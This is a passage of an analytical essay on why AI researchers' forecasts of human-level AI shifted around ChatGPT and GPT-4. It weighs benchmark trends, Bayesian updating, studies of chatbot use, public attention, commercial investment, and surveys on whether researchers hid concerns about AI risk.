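GPT-4's unicorn drawing is better evidence of general ability than an exam answer, because GPT-4 is less likely to have memorized it. But Bubeck's team at Microsoft chose the questions and judged the answers, and a set of examples can't show how often GPT-4 would succeed. Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3 were biased the other way, because they picked questions it was likely to get wrong. According to The Decoder, Bubeck's team considered the early GPT-4 significantly better than ChatGPT and PaLM. OpenAI's tables are stronger evidence of that than the drawing is.

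### Measuring the pace

One model shows what machines can do at a particular time. Researchers need at least two to estimate how fast machines are improving, and at least three to tell whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

Comparing MMLU scores with earlier forecasts shows how surprising the pace was. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the test, published predictions by 73 competitive forecasters of the best score in each of the next few years. Their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher beat the 2022 figure six months early, and Chinchilla beat the 2023 figure fifteen months early. GPT-4 then beat the 2023 figure by 23 points. AI researchers may have expected something different from these forecasters, but DeepMind's papers showed by March 2022 that progress was ahead of the forecasts.

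People who followed OpenAI's main releases instead would have had the impression that progress was speeding up. ChatGPT came out thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If we use GPT-3.5's score for ChatGPT, MMLU scores rose by about 26 points over the first interval and 16 over the second, so the rate went from less than one point a month to nearly five.

Much of this apparent acceleration came from the timing of the releases, because OpenAI already had a version of GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. A researcher who thought OpenAI had developed GPT-4 in the fifteen weeks between the two releases would have overestimated the pace.

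OpenAI could also predict part of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. Its researchers measured the "loss" of smaller models, meaning how badly they predict the next piece of text, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. From models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of computer code. The team used a similar method to predict how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. This was good evidence that the trend had continued to a much larger scale, but outsiders learned of it only in March 2023. The method also did not cover every ability. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

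### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability in response to evidence. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two hypotheses: A, that more scale keeps bringing broad gains, and B, that the gains level off. If E is what she observes, then

odds of A to B after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the probability of seeing E if A is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

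All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher starts at odds of 1 to 4. She thinks GPT-3's and ChatGPT's results were each twice as likely under A as under B, and GPT-4's were three times as likely.

| After | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 12 to 4 | 75% |

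This researcher changes her estimate at every step, but she doesn't consider continued gains more likely than not until March 2023. A journalist who asked her each year which hypothesis she believed would think she had changed her mind suddenly at GPT-4, even though GPT-3 had affected her as much as ChatGPT did.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one measures what a model adds to the evidence she already has, so ChatGPT's ratio would be close to 1 for someone who already knew text-davinci-002 well.

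AI Impacts asked for probabilities and dates, so the first step should appear in its 2022 survey. In the example, GPT-3 accounts for 13 of the 55 points by which the probability rises. If forecast dates moved in the same proportion, about three years of the fourteen-year shift between the 2016 and 2023 forecasts would have happened by 2022, making that year's forecast 2058. The actual forecast was 2060. The two-year difference is too small to rule out the account, since changes in data cleaning alone moved the 2022 date by a year.

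But the example leaves out PaLM. If we also give PaLM an invented ratio of 2, the researcher is at 50% before the 2022 survey begins and at 86% after GPT-4. Nearly half of her change then comes before the survey, which should have given a date of about 2055. Converting probabilities into years like this is crude, but a date that early is hard to reconcile with the actual forecast, which moved by one year, or with the 2022 respondents' dates for full automation, which were later than those in 2016. The average researcher did not update at every step, though some probably did.

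A growing sense that AI progress was speeding up doesn't clearly explain the shift either. The share of respondents who thought progress in their own area had sped up was only slightly higher in 2023 than in 2022. But that question wasn't specifically about language models, and someone working on another kind of AI could have been amazed by GPT-4 without seeing faster progress in her own area.

### Why the change could have come late

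People may judge a machine by whether it passes some threshold, and pay little attention to how close it came. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam and GPT-4 passed. If researchers think like this, their forecasts could stay the same while scores rise and then change all at once. This would explain the flat 2022 survey only if many researchers had similar thresholds. Otherwise the average would have moved gradually, even if each person's forecast changed suddenly.

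A well-known pass mark could give people similar thresholds. But forecasts for single tasks barely changed, so those thresholds would have to apply to people's general impression of these programs, such as whether they are intelligent at all.

Many researchers may instead have believed that language models lacked some ingredient that reasoning requires. They would have expected larger models to know more and write better anyway, so most of what GPT-3 did would have been little evidence either way. Only progress at reasoning would have counted against their view. Early results fitted this view. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst MMLU subjects involved mathematics or calculation, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Gopher improved less on mathematical reasoning and common sense than on other tasks, and *Scaling Language Models* raises the possibility that this was a limit of the whole approach.

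In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck said he thought GPT-3 had "basically solved language", but he did not see that as intelligence. He first attributed GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, because he couldn't see how real intelligence could come from such simple components. GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn changed his mind in one night. In the invented example, a researcher like this might have likelihood ratios of 1 for GPT-3, 1 for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4, so she would stay at 20% for three years and then jump to 75%.

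This explanation fits the surveys better than a steady change in views does. But PaLM matched children on word problems in April 2022, and Kojima and colleagues published their one-sentence prompt in May. Researchers who were waiting for signs of reasoning already had some before the survey began, unless they had missed or doubted them.

Even after GPT-4's release, the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, Grace and colleagues report. But respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered more to the past decade's progress than better algorithms, which is closer to what a believer in scale would expect. Many answers to that question were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests some people misunderstood it, and a ranking from 2023 alone can't show whether the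 belief was new.

The surveys would also have moved late if most researchers had only started paying attention late. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether evidence arrives over three years or in one spring, because likelihood ratios of 2, 2 and 3 multiply to 12 either way. A researcher who ignored language models until ChatGPT, then tried it and GPT-4 and read about the earlier ones, would go from 20% to 75% within a few months, without a sharp threshold or a belief in a missing ingredient. Many people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML work on other kinds of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they had little reason to test a language model.

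## What free access and public attention changed

From 30 November 2022, researchers who had never tried a language model could use ChatGPT in a browser for free. Within weeks, journalists, students and colleagues were asking them what they thought of it. Free access and public attention could change their forecasts in different ways. Using the model gave them new evidence of what it could do, while the attention could make them think harder about evidence they already had. Attention also brought in money, which was a reason to expect faster progress whatever they thought of ChatGPT itself.

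### Reading about a model and using one

Before ChatGPT, most researchers knew large language models from benchmark scores and from examples that the developers had chosen. How little a chosen example proves depends on how many attempts lie behind it. Suppose a company asks its model to do something hard twenty times and publishes the best answer. A model that succeeds 70% of the time is almost certain to produce at least one good answer. For a model that succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance is

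1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so a good published example is only about 1.14 times as likely from the strong model as from the weak one. If a reader asks the question herself, once, and gets a good answer, the likelihood ratio is 70% to 10%, or 7. (These numbers are invented.)

Benchmark tables include failures as well as successes, but someone else chose the questions. A researcher with her own access can ask about her specialty, where she knows the right answer and often knows whether anyone has published it. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who studies AI in medicine, was asking ChatGPT medical questions within a day of its release.

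Weeks of use can also lower someone's opinion of a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that these systems were "impressive but not robust". He said the first demonstration looks incredible, but people have seen the weaknesses by the hundredth.

First-hand use did not impress everyone. OpenAI let outside testers try the chatbot before its release, but according to Kahn they didn't take to it as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and released the general one instead. If the testers had much the same chatbot as the public, the model's abilities don't easily explain their lukewarm response. One likely difference is that the public could see what other people were doing with it.

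### What studies of use have found

The experiment closest in time to the change in researchers' views ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and managers, to do two writing tasks typical of their jobs. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were shown how to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to sign up for a tool.

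The people who got ChatGPT became both more concerned and more excited about AI's future effects on their occupation. Their overall optimism rose by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. When Noy and Zhang asked again two weeks and two months later, the differences between the groups had disappeared.

The experiment affected people's use of ChatGPT for longer than it affected their feelings towards AI at work. After two months, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the comparison group. The effect on feelings wore off within two weeks, and it may have faded partly because people in the comparison group tried ChatGPT themselves. Such a brief reaction is a poor explanation for forecasts that researchers gave in October 2023, although a revised date for human-level machines might last longer than a feeling.

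Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran a similar experiment in July 2023 on 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and told the other 537 to do without it. The users were no more afraid of losing their jobs than the comparison group. They were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. If trying a chatbot had caused the alarm of that spring, one would expect the users to have become more worried. But the session took about half an hour, and some of the comparison group must have used ChatGPT before, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of a first encounter or of months of use.

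People can also change their minds without using a model. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and told some of them how experts had assessed ChatGPT. This information shifted those workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they later used ChatGPT.

Studies comparing AI users with non-users have had mixed results. Hiring Lab found that American users expected AI to replace a share of jobs about 5 percentage points larger than non-users did, but it found no such pattern in Japan. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work.

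Experience may not make people better judges either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted the choices AI models would make. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, heavy users, paying users and people who had used that model were no more accurate than other participants.

All of these studies sampled workers or the general public. The closest thing to an experiment on researchers used students. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), student teams wrote one-page proposals in NLP and machine learning, some with AI and some without, and answered questions about AI before and after. Among the 19 students in the AI condition, the rating of AI's helpfulness rose from 3.25 to 3.57 on a five-point scale. Their rating of how much it sped up the work was 3.21, below the 3.53 they had expected. Human reviewers gave the proposals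 from both conditions the same average score, 3.6 out of 5, so the students came to think AI more helpful without any sign that it had improved their proposals. With so few students, the changes could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for established researchers is only correlational. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues report a May 2024 survey of 582 authors from major AI conferences. They asked the researchers how often they used generative AI and when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system.

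| Use of generative AI | Researchers | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2075 |
| Tried it once or twice, then stopped | 27 | 2088 |
| Every few months | 19 | 2055 |
| About once a month | 44 | 2050 |
| About once a week | 93 | 2050 |
| About once a day | 92 | 2048 |
| More than once a day | 151 | 2043 |

Heavier users gave earlier dates, but the largest gap depends on the 27 people who had tried the tools and stopped using them. People who used AI several times a day gave dates seven years earlier than monthly users did. Researchers who already expect rapid progress have more reason to use the tools, so the belief could have caused the use. Dreksler and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for testing many relationships. The question was also about subjective experience rather than ability, and someone could expect very capable machines that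 feel nothing.

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned AI researchers access to a chatbot and then collected their forecasts. The claim that first-hand use changed their forecasts therefore depends mainly on their own accounts and on comparisons between people who had access at different times.

### People who had access earlier

If researchers changed their forecasts late because they could not try the models, those with early access should have changed theirs sooner and been less surprised by ChatGPT. Callison-Burch's account fits both predictions. He told Quanta Magazine that trying GPT-3 in 2020 had given him a "career-existential crisis", and he felt prepared when ChatGPT arrived. Potts also says his surprise came with his group's early access.

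Others with access don't fit this explanation so well. Dugan was showing people GPT-3 on his laptop, yet he dismissed the believers in scaling until ChatGPT came out. Iz Beltagy was a lead research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, where OpenAI had given some groups early access to GPT-3. He recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day" when ChatGPT was released. He may not have used GPT-3 much, but his colleagues' experience with it had evidently not prepared everyone around him. A week after the release, at an NLP conference called EMNLP, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last EMNLP.

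Google is a harder case to judge because its models were internal. Bender told Quanta Magazine that in the months after GPT-3 came out, Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, saw people around her pushing to build something bigger than OpenAI's model. Dreksler and colleagues note that in 2022 a Google engineer claimed a large language model had developed subjective experience, and that some commentators dismissed the claim as premature. Both episodes came before ChatGPT, so at least some people inside Google reacted strongly to early models. But neither wanting a bigger model nor believing that a model has subjective experience amounts to forecasting human-level AI. Nobody appears to have surveyed Google staff to compare those who could use internal chatbots with those who could not.

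LeCun, at Meta, fits only the second prediction, since he saw nothing revolutionary in ChatGPT. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that AI researchers generally agreed with his main points. If so, any change in their forecasts must have come from something other than the technique behind ChatGPT, such as their own use of it or the reaction to it.

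Early access explains when some researchers changed their minds. But the cases of Dugan and Beltagy show that a researcher could have access to GPT-3, or work near people who did, and still be taken aback by ChatGPT in December 2022.

### When everyone started asking

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, according to Kahn, while Facebook took ten months. Estimates of how many people used ChatGPT by early 2023 differ a good deal, but Noy and Zhang provide an independent check. Of the professionals they recruited, 70% had heard of ChatGPT before the experiment and 32% had used it. People who do paid studies online probably try new software sooner than most, but these shares are still high for a product about two months old.

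Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, studied company websites, public statements by well-known technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He argues that executives and journalists together built up the excitement by presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, dwelling on their uncanny behaviour, portraying a battle between technology giants and promising either salvation or apocalypse. His definition of hype includes exaggeration and implausibility, so he assumes from the start that the claims were overblown. His study helps explain how ChatGPT became a public event, but it cannot show whether researchers who revised their forecasts at the time were wrong to do so.

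The attention mostly brought researchers questions. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that she had spoken to a journalist perhaps once or twice before ChatGPT. Afterwards she appeared on *60 Minutes*. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria lost count of the tutorials he gave in 2023, after years of trying to interest people in the subject. Callison-Burch was invited to testify before Congress.

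A journalist's question can change what an AI researcher expects without giving her any new facts about a model, because she may never have worked out a forecast before. If a cousin asks whether his son should train as a translator, she has to estimate roughly how many years the job will last. To do that, she has to put together things she had noticed separately, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, PaLM's solutions to word problems and her own students' complaints that their thesis topics had stopped making sense. The evidence may be two years old, but she may be considering all of it together for the first time.

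Some of the questions came with evidence. Soon after the release, Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, was about to teach a class when a student showed her a paper with her name and title on it and asked if she could answer a few questions. She leafed through it, trying to remember writing it, until the student burst out laughing and told her that ChatGPT had produced it. She had only ten minutes and didn't read every line, so the trick is weak evidence of the paper's quality. But she learned more from it than she would have from another benchmark score, and she hadn't gone looking for it.

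The same thing happened on a larger scale as people in other fields tried ChatGPT on their own work. A specialist in grammar can't easily tell whether a model writes good legal letters or useful code, but lawyers and programmers can. Their reactions were a rough test of how general the model was, which matters for a forecast about machines doing every task. Bowman welcomed the many people from other fields who began to look at the models, but he told Quanta Magazine that good work was "getting drowned out in noise". Researchers could learn from these reactions only if they could tell the informed ones from the hasty ones.

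Researchers did not simply adopt the public's view. In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the American public thought AI systems were more likely than not to be intelligent already, in the sense of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments, compared with 40% of AI researchers. Researchers were also slightly less likely to say that current systems had subjective experience. The two groups would probably have been closer on what existing models could do if public excitement had driven researchers' views.

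Public attention also led researchers to use the models more, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of first-hand use. Dugan remembers seeing nothing but work on prompting and evaluating language models at EMNLP in December 2023. Many researchers had moved into the area because their old topics had become pointless or because their employers wanted them to. Some respondents to the AI Impacts survey in October 2023 had probably been working with chatbots for months, and might never have opened one if ChatGPT had remained obscure.

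### The commercial race as evidence

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI of as much as $10 billion. According to company documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. The full $10 billion would have covered about 24 years of spending at that rate. OpenAI also expected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, so it could not have paid for much larger models out of its own sales.

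Google reportedly declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. According to Kahn, this was because Google had more than 90% of the search market and got about 60% of its income from search, and Microsoft reportedly planned to put ChatGPT into its rival search engine, Bing. Google had previously moved more slowly, which observers cited by Carpenter, including LeCun, attributed to the greater risk to its reputation if a chatbot misbehaved. After ChatGPT, Google also risked losing customers by holding back. It told staff in a layoff notice that it was getting ready to share "entirely new experiences" based on AI, and it released its own chatbot, Bard, before AI Impacts opened its 2023 survey.

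None of this changed what GPT-3.5 could do, but it was relevant to when more capable systems would arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks that human-level machines will need K times as much computing power as today's largest models, and that the amount companies use grows by a factor g each year. The wait in years is

t = ln K / ln g

Suppose a researcher thinks a goal needs a million times as much computing power as is available now. If the amount available doubles every year, she can expect to wait about 20 years. If the race to build AI persuades her that it will grow by a factor of 2.8 a year, the wait falls to about 13 years, although her view of what the machines need hasn't changed. For a goal that needs only a thousand times as much, the wait falls from about ten years to just under seven, also by about a third. These numbers are invented, and computing power is only one input to progress.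 But the expected waits for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation in the AI Impacts surveys shrank by similar proportions between 2022 and 2023.

This explanation doesn't easily fit the forecasts for individual tasks, which barely moved, because more money should have brought those dates forward too. Researchers may have thought that money for chatbots would do little for laundry-folding robots. That could explain the forecasts for some tasks, but not for many others, including ones close to what language models do.

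A researcher could also have expected much of the race before ChatGPT. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI three years earlier, and Kahn reports another $2 billion that the companies had not disclosed. OpenAI was already raising money when it released the chatbot, though it says the timing was a coincidence. According to Bender, Google's staff had been trying to outdo OpenAI since GPT-3. For people in the industry, the news of January 2023 mostly showed how large the race was. Academics who had paid little attention to company labs had more to learn from it. Within days of EMNLP, Rajani's manager at the AI firm Hugging Face told her that the company had dismissed some of its research team and that the rest would build or tune large models.

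Investors can also be wrong, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence about a technology than about its future funding. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Kahn that AGI was "just silly". He could have believed that and still expected Microsoft's billions to produce better chatbots.

Competition also gave researchers reason to worry more. DeepMind had held back Sparrow and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, while OpenAI released a chatbot that made things up and gained more users and more money than either. Other companies could reasonably conclude that caution would lose them users and money, and a researcher who saw this could raise her estimate of the danger without changing her view of the technology. However, the median estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts surveys did not rise in 2023.

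## Whether researchers changed their beliefs or began to voice them

In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known AI researchers began to warn in public that the technology might cause a catastrophe. But in anonymous surveys, the average researcher's estimate of that danger was about the same in the autumn of 2023 as in the summer of 2022. One explanation is that many researchers had been worried for years and only then began to say so. This could explain much of the change that people saw in the news, but it can't explain why researchers gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because they gave those anonymously too.

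### Private opinions and public ones

The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea of preference falsification in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). On his account, someone deciding what to say in public weighs the effect of her words, how other people will treat her for them, and the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. One person's words seldom change the outcome, so in practice she chooses between protecting her reputation and being honest. If the social penalty is large enough, she states a view she doesn't hold. Kuran's term covers this as well as keeping quiet, which is mostly what people suspect AI researchers of doing before 2023.

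Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about other people's opinions. It often accompanies preference falsification, but either can occur alone. Employees who praise a manager's plan when they all know that everyone dislikes it are falsifying their preferences without misjudging each other. Researchers who never discuss a subject may each mistake the others' silence for lack of interest, without anyone pretending.

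What would get people to speak depends on why they are silent. A published survey could quickly end pluralistic ignorance by showing that a supposedly rare opinion is common. It would do little for someone who knows her colleagues agree with her but fears her employer.

### How one voice can become a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a small difference between people can decide whether a crowd acts. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to speaking out. Suppose each of 100 researchers will call AI dangerous in public once a certain number of others, the researcher's threshold, have done so. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with 2, until all 100 have spoken.

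If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so everyone else stays silent.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and let xₜ be the share who have spoken after t rounds. Then

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

and the process stops when x = F(x), because nobody else's threshold has been reached.

The two groups of 100 could have exactly the same private opinions, but one would look unanimous and the other indifferent. Counting public statements therefore isn't enough to work out what people privately think. In the silent group, a single phone call from a journalist that persuaded one researcher to speak second would lead all the others to speak. ChatGPT could have ended a silence in this way without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

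However, the same arithmetic applies when people adopt each other's beliefs. If a researcher starts to believe in a danger once five respected colleagues do, her threshold is the number of colleagues it takes to persuade her, and public statements spread just as quickly. A sudden wave of warnings fits both explanations, so we need evidence of what researchers privately thought before it began to tell them apart.

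### The case that 2023 lifted a taboo

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, is the researcher most closely associated with the claim that there was a taboo. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists "taboos among AI researchers" among the topics of its interview with him. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from the autumn of 2023, he said he had first come across the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence only about a decade before, and that in machine learning "it was not a subject".

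AI researchers voiced concern about the technology in two public appeals in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts backed the call, according to Mannie (2023) in Global News, and Bengio was one of them. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. Hinton and Bengio came first on the list, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories, according to Obsolete.

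Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times at the time that some of the industry leaders who signed had expressed their concerns only in private. He added that even people in the field wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were worried. Hendrycks was in a good position to know, since he had asked people to sign. But he also wanted the concern to look widespread, and the people he talked to were not a representative sample of the field.

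The order of events looks like Granovetter's example, with a few famous people speaking in March and a crowd following in May. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the first letter, so many researchers could have reacted to the model independently. Signing the second text also meant agreeing to something different. Someone who thought a six-month pause was unworkable could still agree that extinction deserved attention, so the second list could have attracted new names even if nobody had changed their mind or become more willing to speak.

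The subject was also less taboo before ChatGPT than it can be made to sound. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, published a book about the danger, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. David Krueger, one of Bengio's master's students, was openly concerned about it. Bengio says he didn't pay much attention to Krueger's worries, but he doesn't say that anyone punished Krueger for them.

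If a taboo kept Bengio quiet about extinction, it did not stop him from criticising uses of AI. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reports that he and more than two dozen other researchers called on Amazon to stop selling facial-recognition software to police. He also helped steer the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

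People who worked for companies had more to lose by speaking out. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, though he had also changed his mind about the systems' reasoning. Google had forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 and later Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its AI ethics team. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, especially after Gebru's ouster, according to TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*.

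Anyone at Google could see from these cases that they might lose their job for criticism. But Gebru had studied harms that language models were already causing, such as reproducing bias, so the cases don't show that Google punished people for expecting powerful AI soon. They also don't explain why university researchers were quiet.

Several months after the May statement, Bengio told Obsolete that the share of people in machine learning who paid attention to existential risk had perhaps gone from 0.1% to 5%, and that a majority still felt uneasy about the question despite the letters. These were offhand guesses, but a taboo that had simply been hiding a common opinion should have mostly gone by then.

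### What language researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers about the field's ongoing debates. The survey ran in May and June 2022, just after Google announced PaLM and about six months before ChatGPT. Sam Bowman, who had complained of underclaiming the year before, was part of the team.

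Respondents saw about 30 statements and chose among agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. The team left out a neutral option to make people consider where they stood, but respondents could also call a statement ill-posed, say they were insufficiently informed or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of the field would agree with each one by picking one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team used the middle of each range to calculate the average guess. These guesses make the survey valuable here because comparing them with the actual answers can directly reveal pluralistic ignorance.

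The results cover the 327 respondents who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional body, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. Academics outnumbered people in industry by more than three to one, so the survey is a poor guide to what staff at the large company laboratories thought.

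Michael and colleagues did not define AGI in their survey and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use. 58% agreed that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were split in much the same way as their own answers. Michael and colleagues concluded that NLP researchers knew the question was controversial.

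More than a third (36%) thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording, so the share who were seriously worried about AI's harms was probably higher. Many more (73%) thought automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

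Nearly a year before the first open letter, then, many researchers could have signed one without changing their minds. If the respondents were typical, 36% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified, or almost 2,300 people in just one branch of AI, found a catastrophe plausible. The May 2023 statement had hundreds of signatories from all branches. The comparison is rough, because people who fill in surveys may be more worried than others, and finding a catastrophe plausible is a weaker position than calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority. Even so, the number of signatures is poor evidence that opinions had shifted, which fits the steady risk estimates in the AI Impacts surveys.

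These researchers had not necessarily been hiding their concern. Women were more likely than average to find a catastrophe plausible (46%), and so were people from underrepresented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this pessimism may come from the harm technology already does to these groups. Women were also less likely than men to agree that a model trained only on text could understand language (37% compared with 58%). Some of the 36% may have shared Gebru's worries about AI more than Hinton's, and critics such as Gebru had been voicing those worries for years.

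### Who misjudged whom

For several other statements, the average guess was a long way from the real answer.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% |
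| Keeping authors anonymous during review is worth restricting early publication | 63% | 51% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The survey's largest gap between what respondents believed and what they thought the field believed was 30 points, on scaling. They thought almost half the field believed in scaling, but only about a sixth did. This gap is in the wrong direction to explain the shift in 2023. If pluralistic ignorance was keeping anyone quiet, it was the sceptics, who were more numerous than they realised, so ending it should have led many more researchers to voice doubts about large models.

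The same is true of the opposing views. Half of the respondents thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. The average guesses of how many people held these views were 12 to 19 points too low. Over 72% thought the field put too much emphasis on scale.

The statement about scaling was extreme, though. It covered practically any important problem, using only established techniques and whatever computing power and data might exist this century. Someone who thought one problem might need a new idea could reject it and still expect larger models to go very far. Many respondents must have held both views, since 57% saw recent work on large models as a step towards AGI. The survey therefore rules out a hidden majority for the strongest belief in scaling, but it doesn't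 show how many people privately held a moderate one.

The close guesses about AGI are also weak evidence that researchers knew one another's views. People who picked one of the five ranges at random would guess 50% on average, which would be close to the real answer on any question that splits the field nearly evenly. Three of the other guesses in the table (on text-only tests, anonymity and dubious research) are also nearer to 50% than the real answers are, as we would expect if some people guessed at random.

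Individual guesses were not very accurate. When Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by confidence in their guesses, even the most accurate group was off by an average of 18.5 points per question, and the completely confident group did worst, at 20.9 points. A researcher who thought only 30% of her colleagues cared about AGI might well have kept quiet at a conference, even though the field's average guess was about right. The survey is therefore strong evidence against a misjudgement shared by the whole field, but only weak evidence against the idea that some individuals felt alone.

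### What anonymous answers can and cannot show

Anonymous respondents risk little socially by answering honestly, so the late dates they forecast in 2022 were probably sincere. But the surveys are much less informative about whether people would have repeated their answers under their own names. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same researchers in 2022 and 2023 what they would say to a journalist or write in a paper, or count what they did say. Michael and colleagues found a possible gap between private and public views on a different subject. Two-thirds of their respondents considered most NLP research scientifically dubious, but respondents' average guess of that share was 19 points lower. The team suggested that the critics may be less likely to voice their views in public.

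Some respondents may also hold back in a survey if they doubt that it is anonymous. In the NLP survey, they could choose "prefer not to say". That answer, "ill-posed" and "insufficiently informed" together made up less than 20% of responses on every question and less than 10% on three-quarters of them. If AGI had been dangerous to discuss, more people would probably have avoided the subject.

Social scientists can measure opinions that people may be ashamed of better with a list experiment than with a direct question. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half those three plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many each person agrees with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single statement. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.9. Then about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and if only 36%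 admit to it when asked directly, the other 14% are hiding it. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI researchers before 2023, so the size of any hidden concern remains unknown.

A simpler explanation for many of the silences is that nobody had asked. An NLP researcher who thought a catastrophe plausible in June 2022 had no obvious occasion to say so, because her papers were on other topics and few journalists were calling. After ChatGPT, journalists called and organisers sent her statements to sign. She would have started speaking about it without ever having felt that the subject was forbidden.

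### Worries kept quiet or arguments never considered

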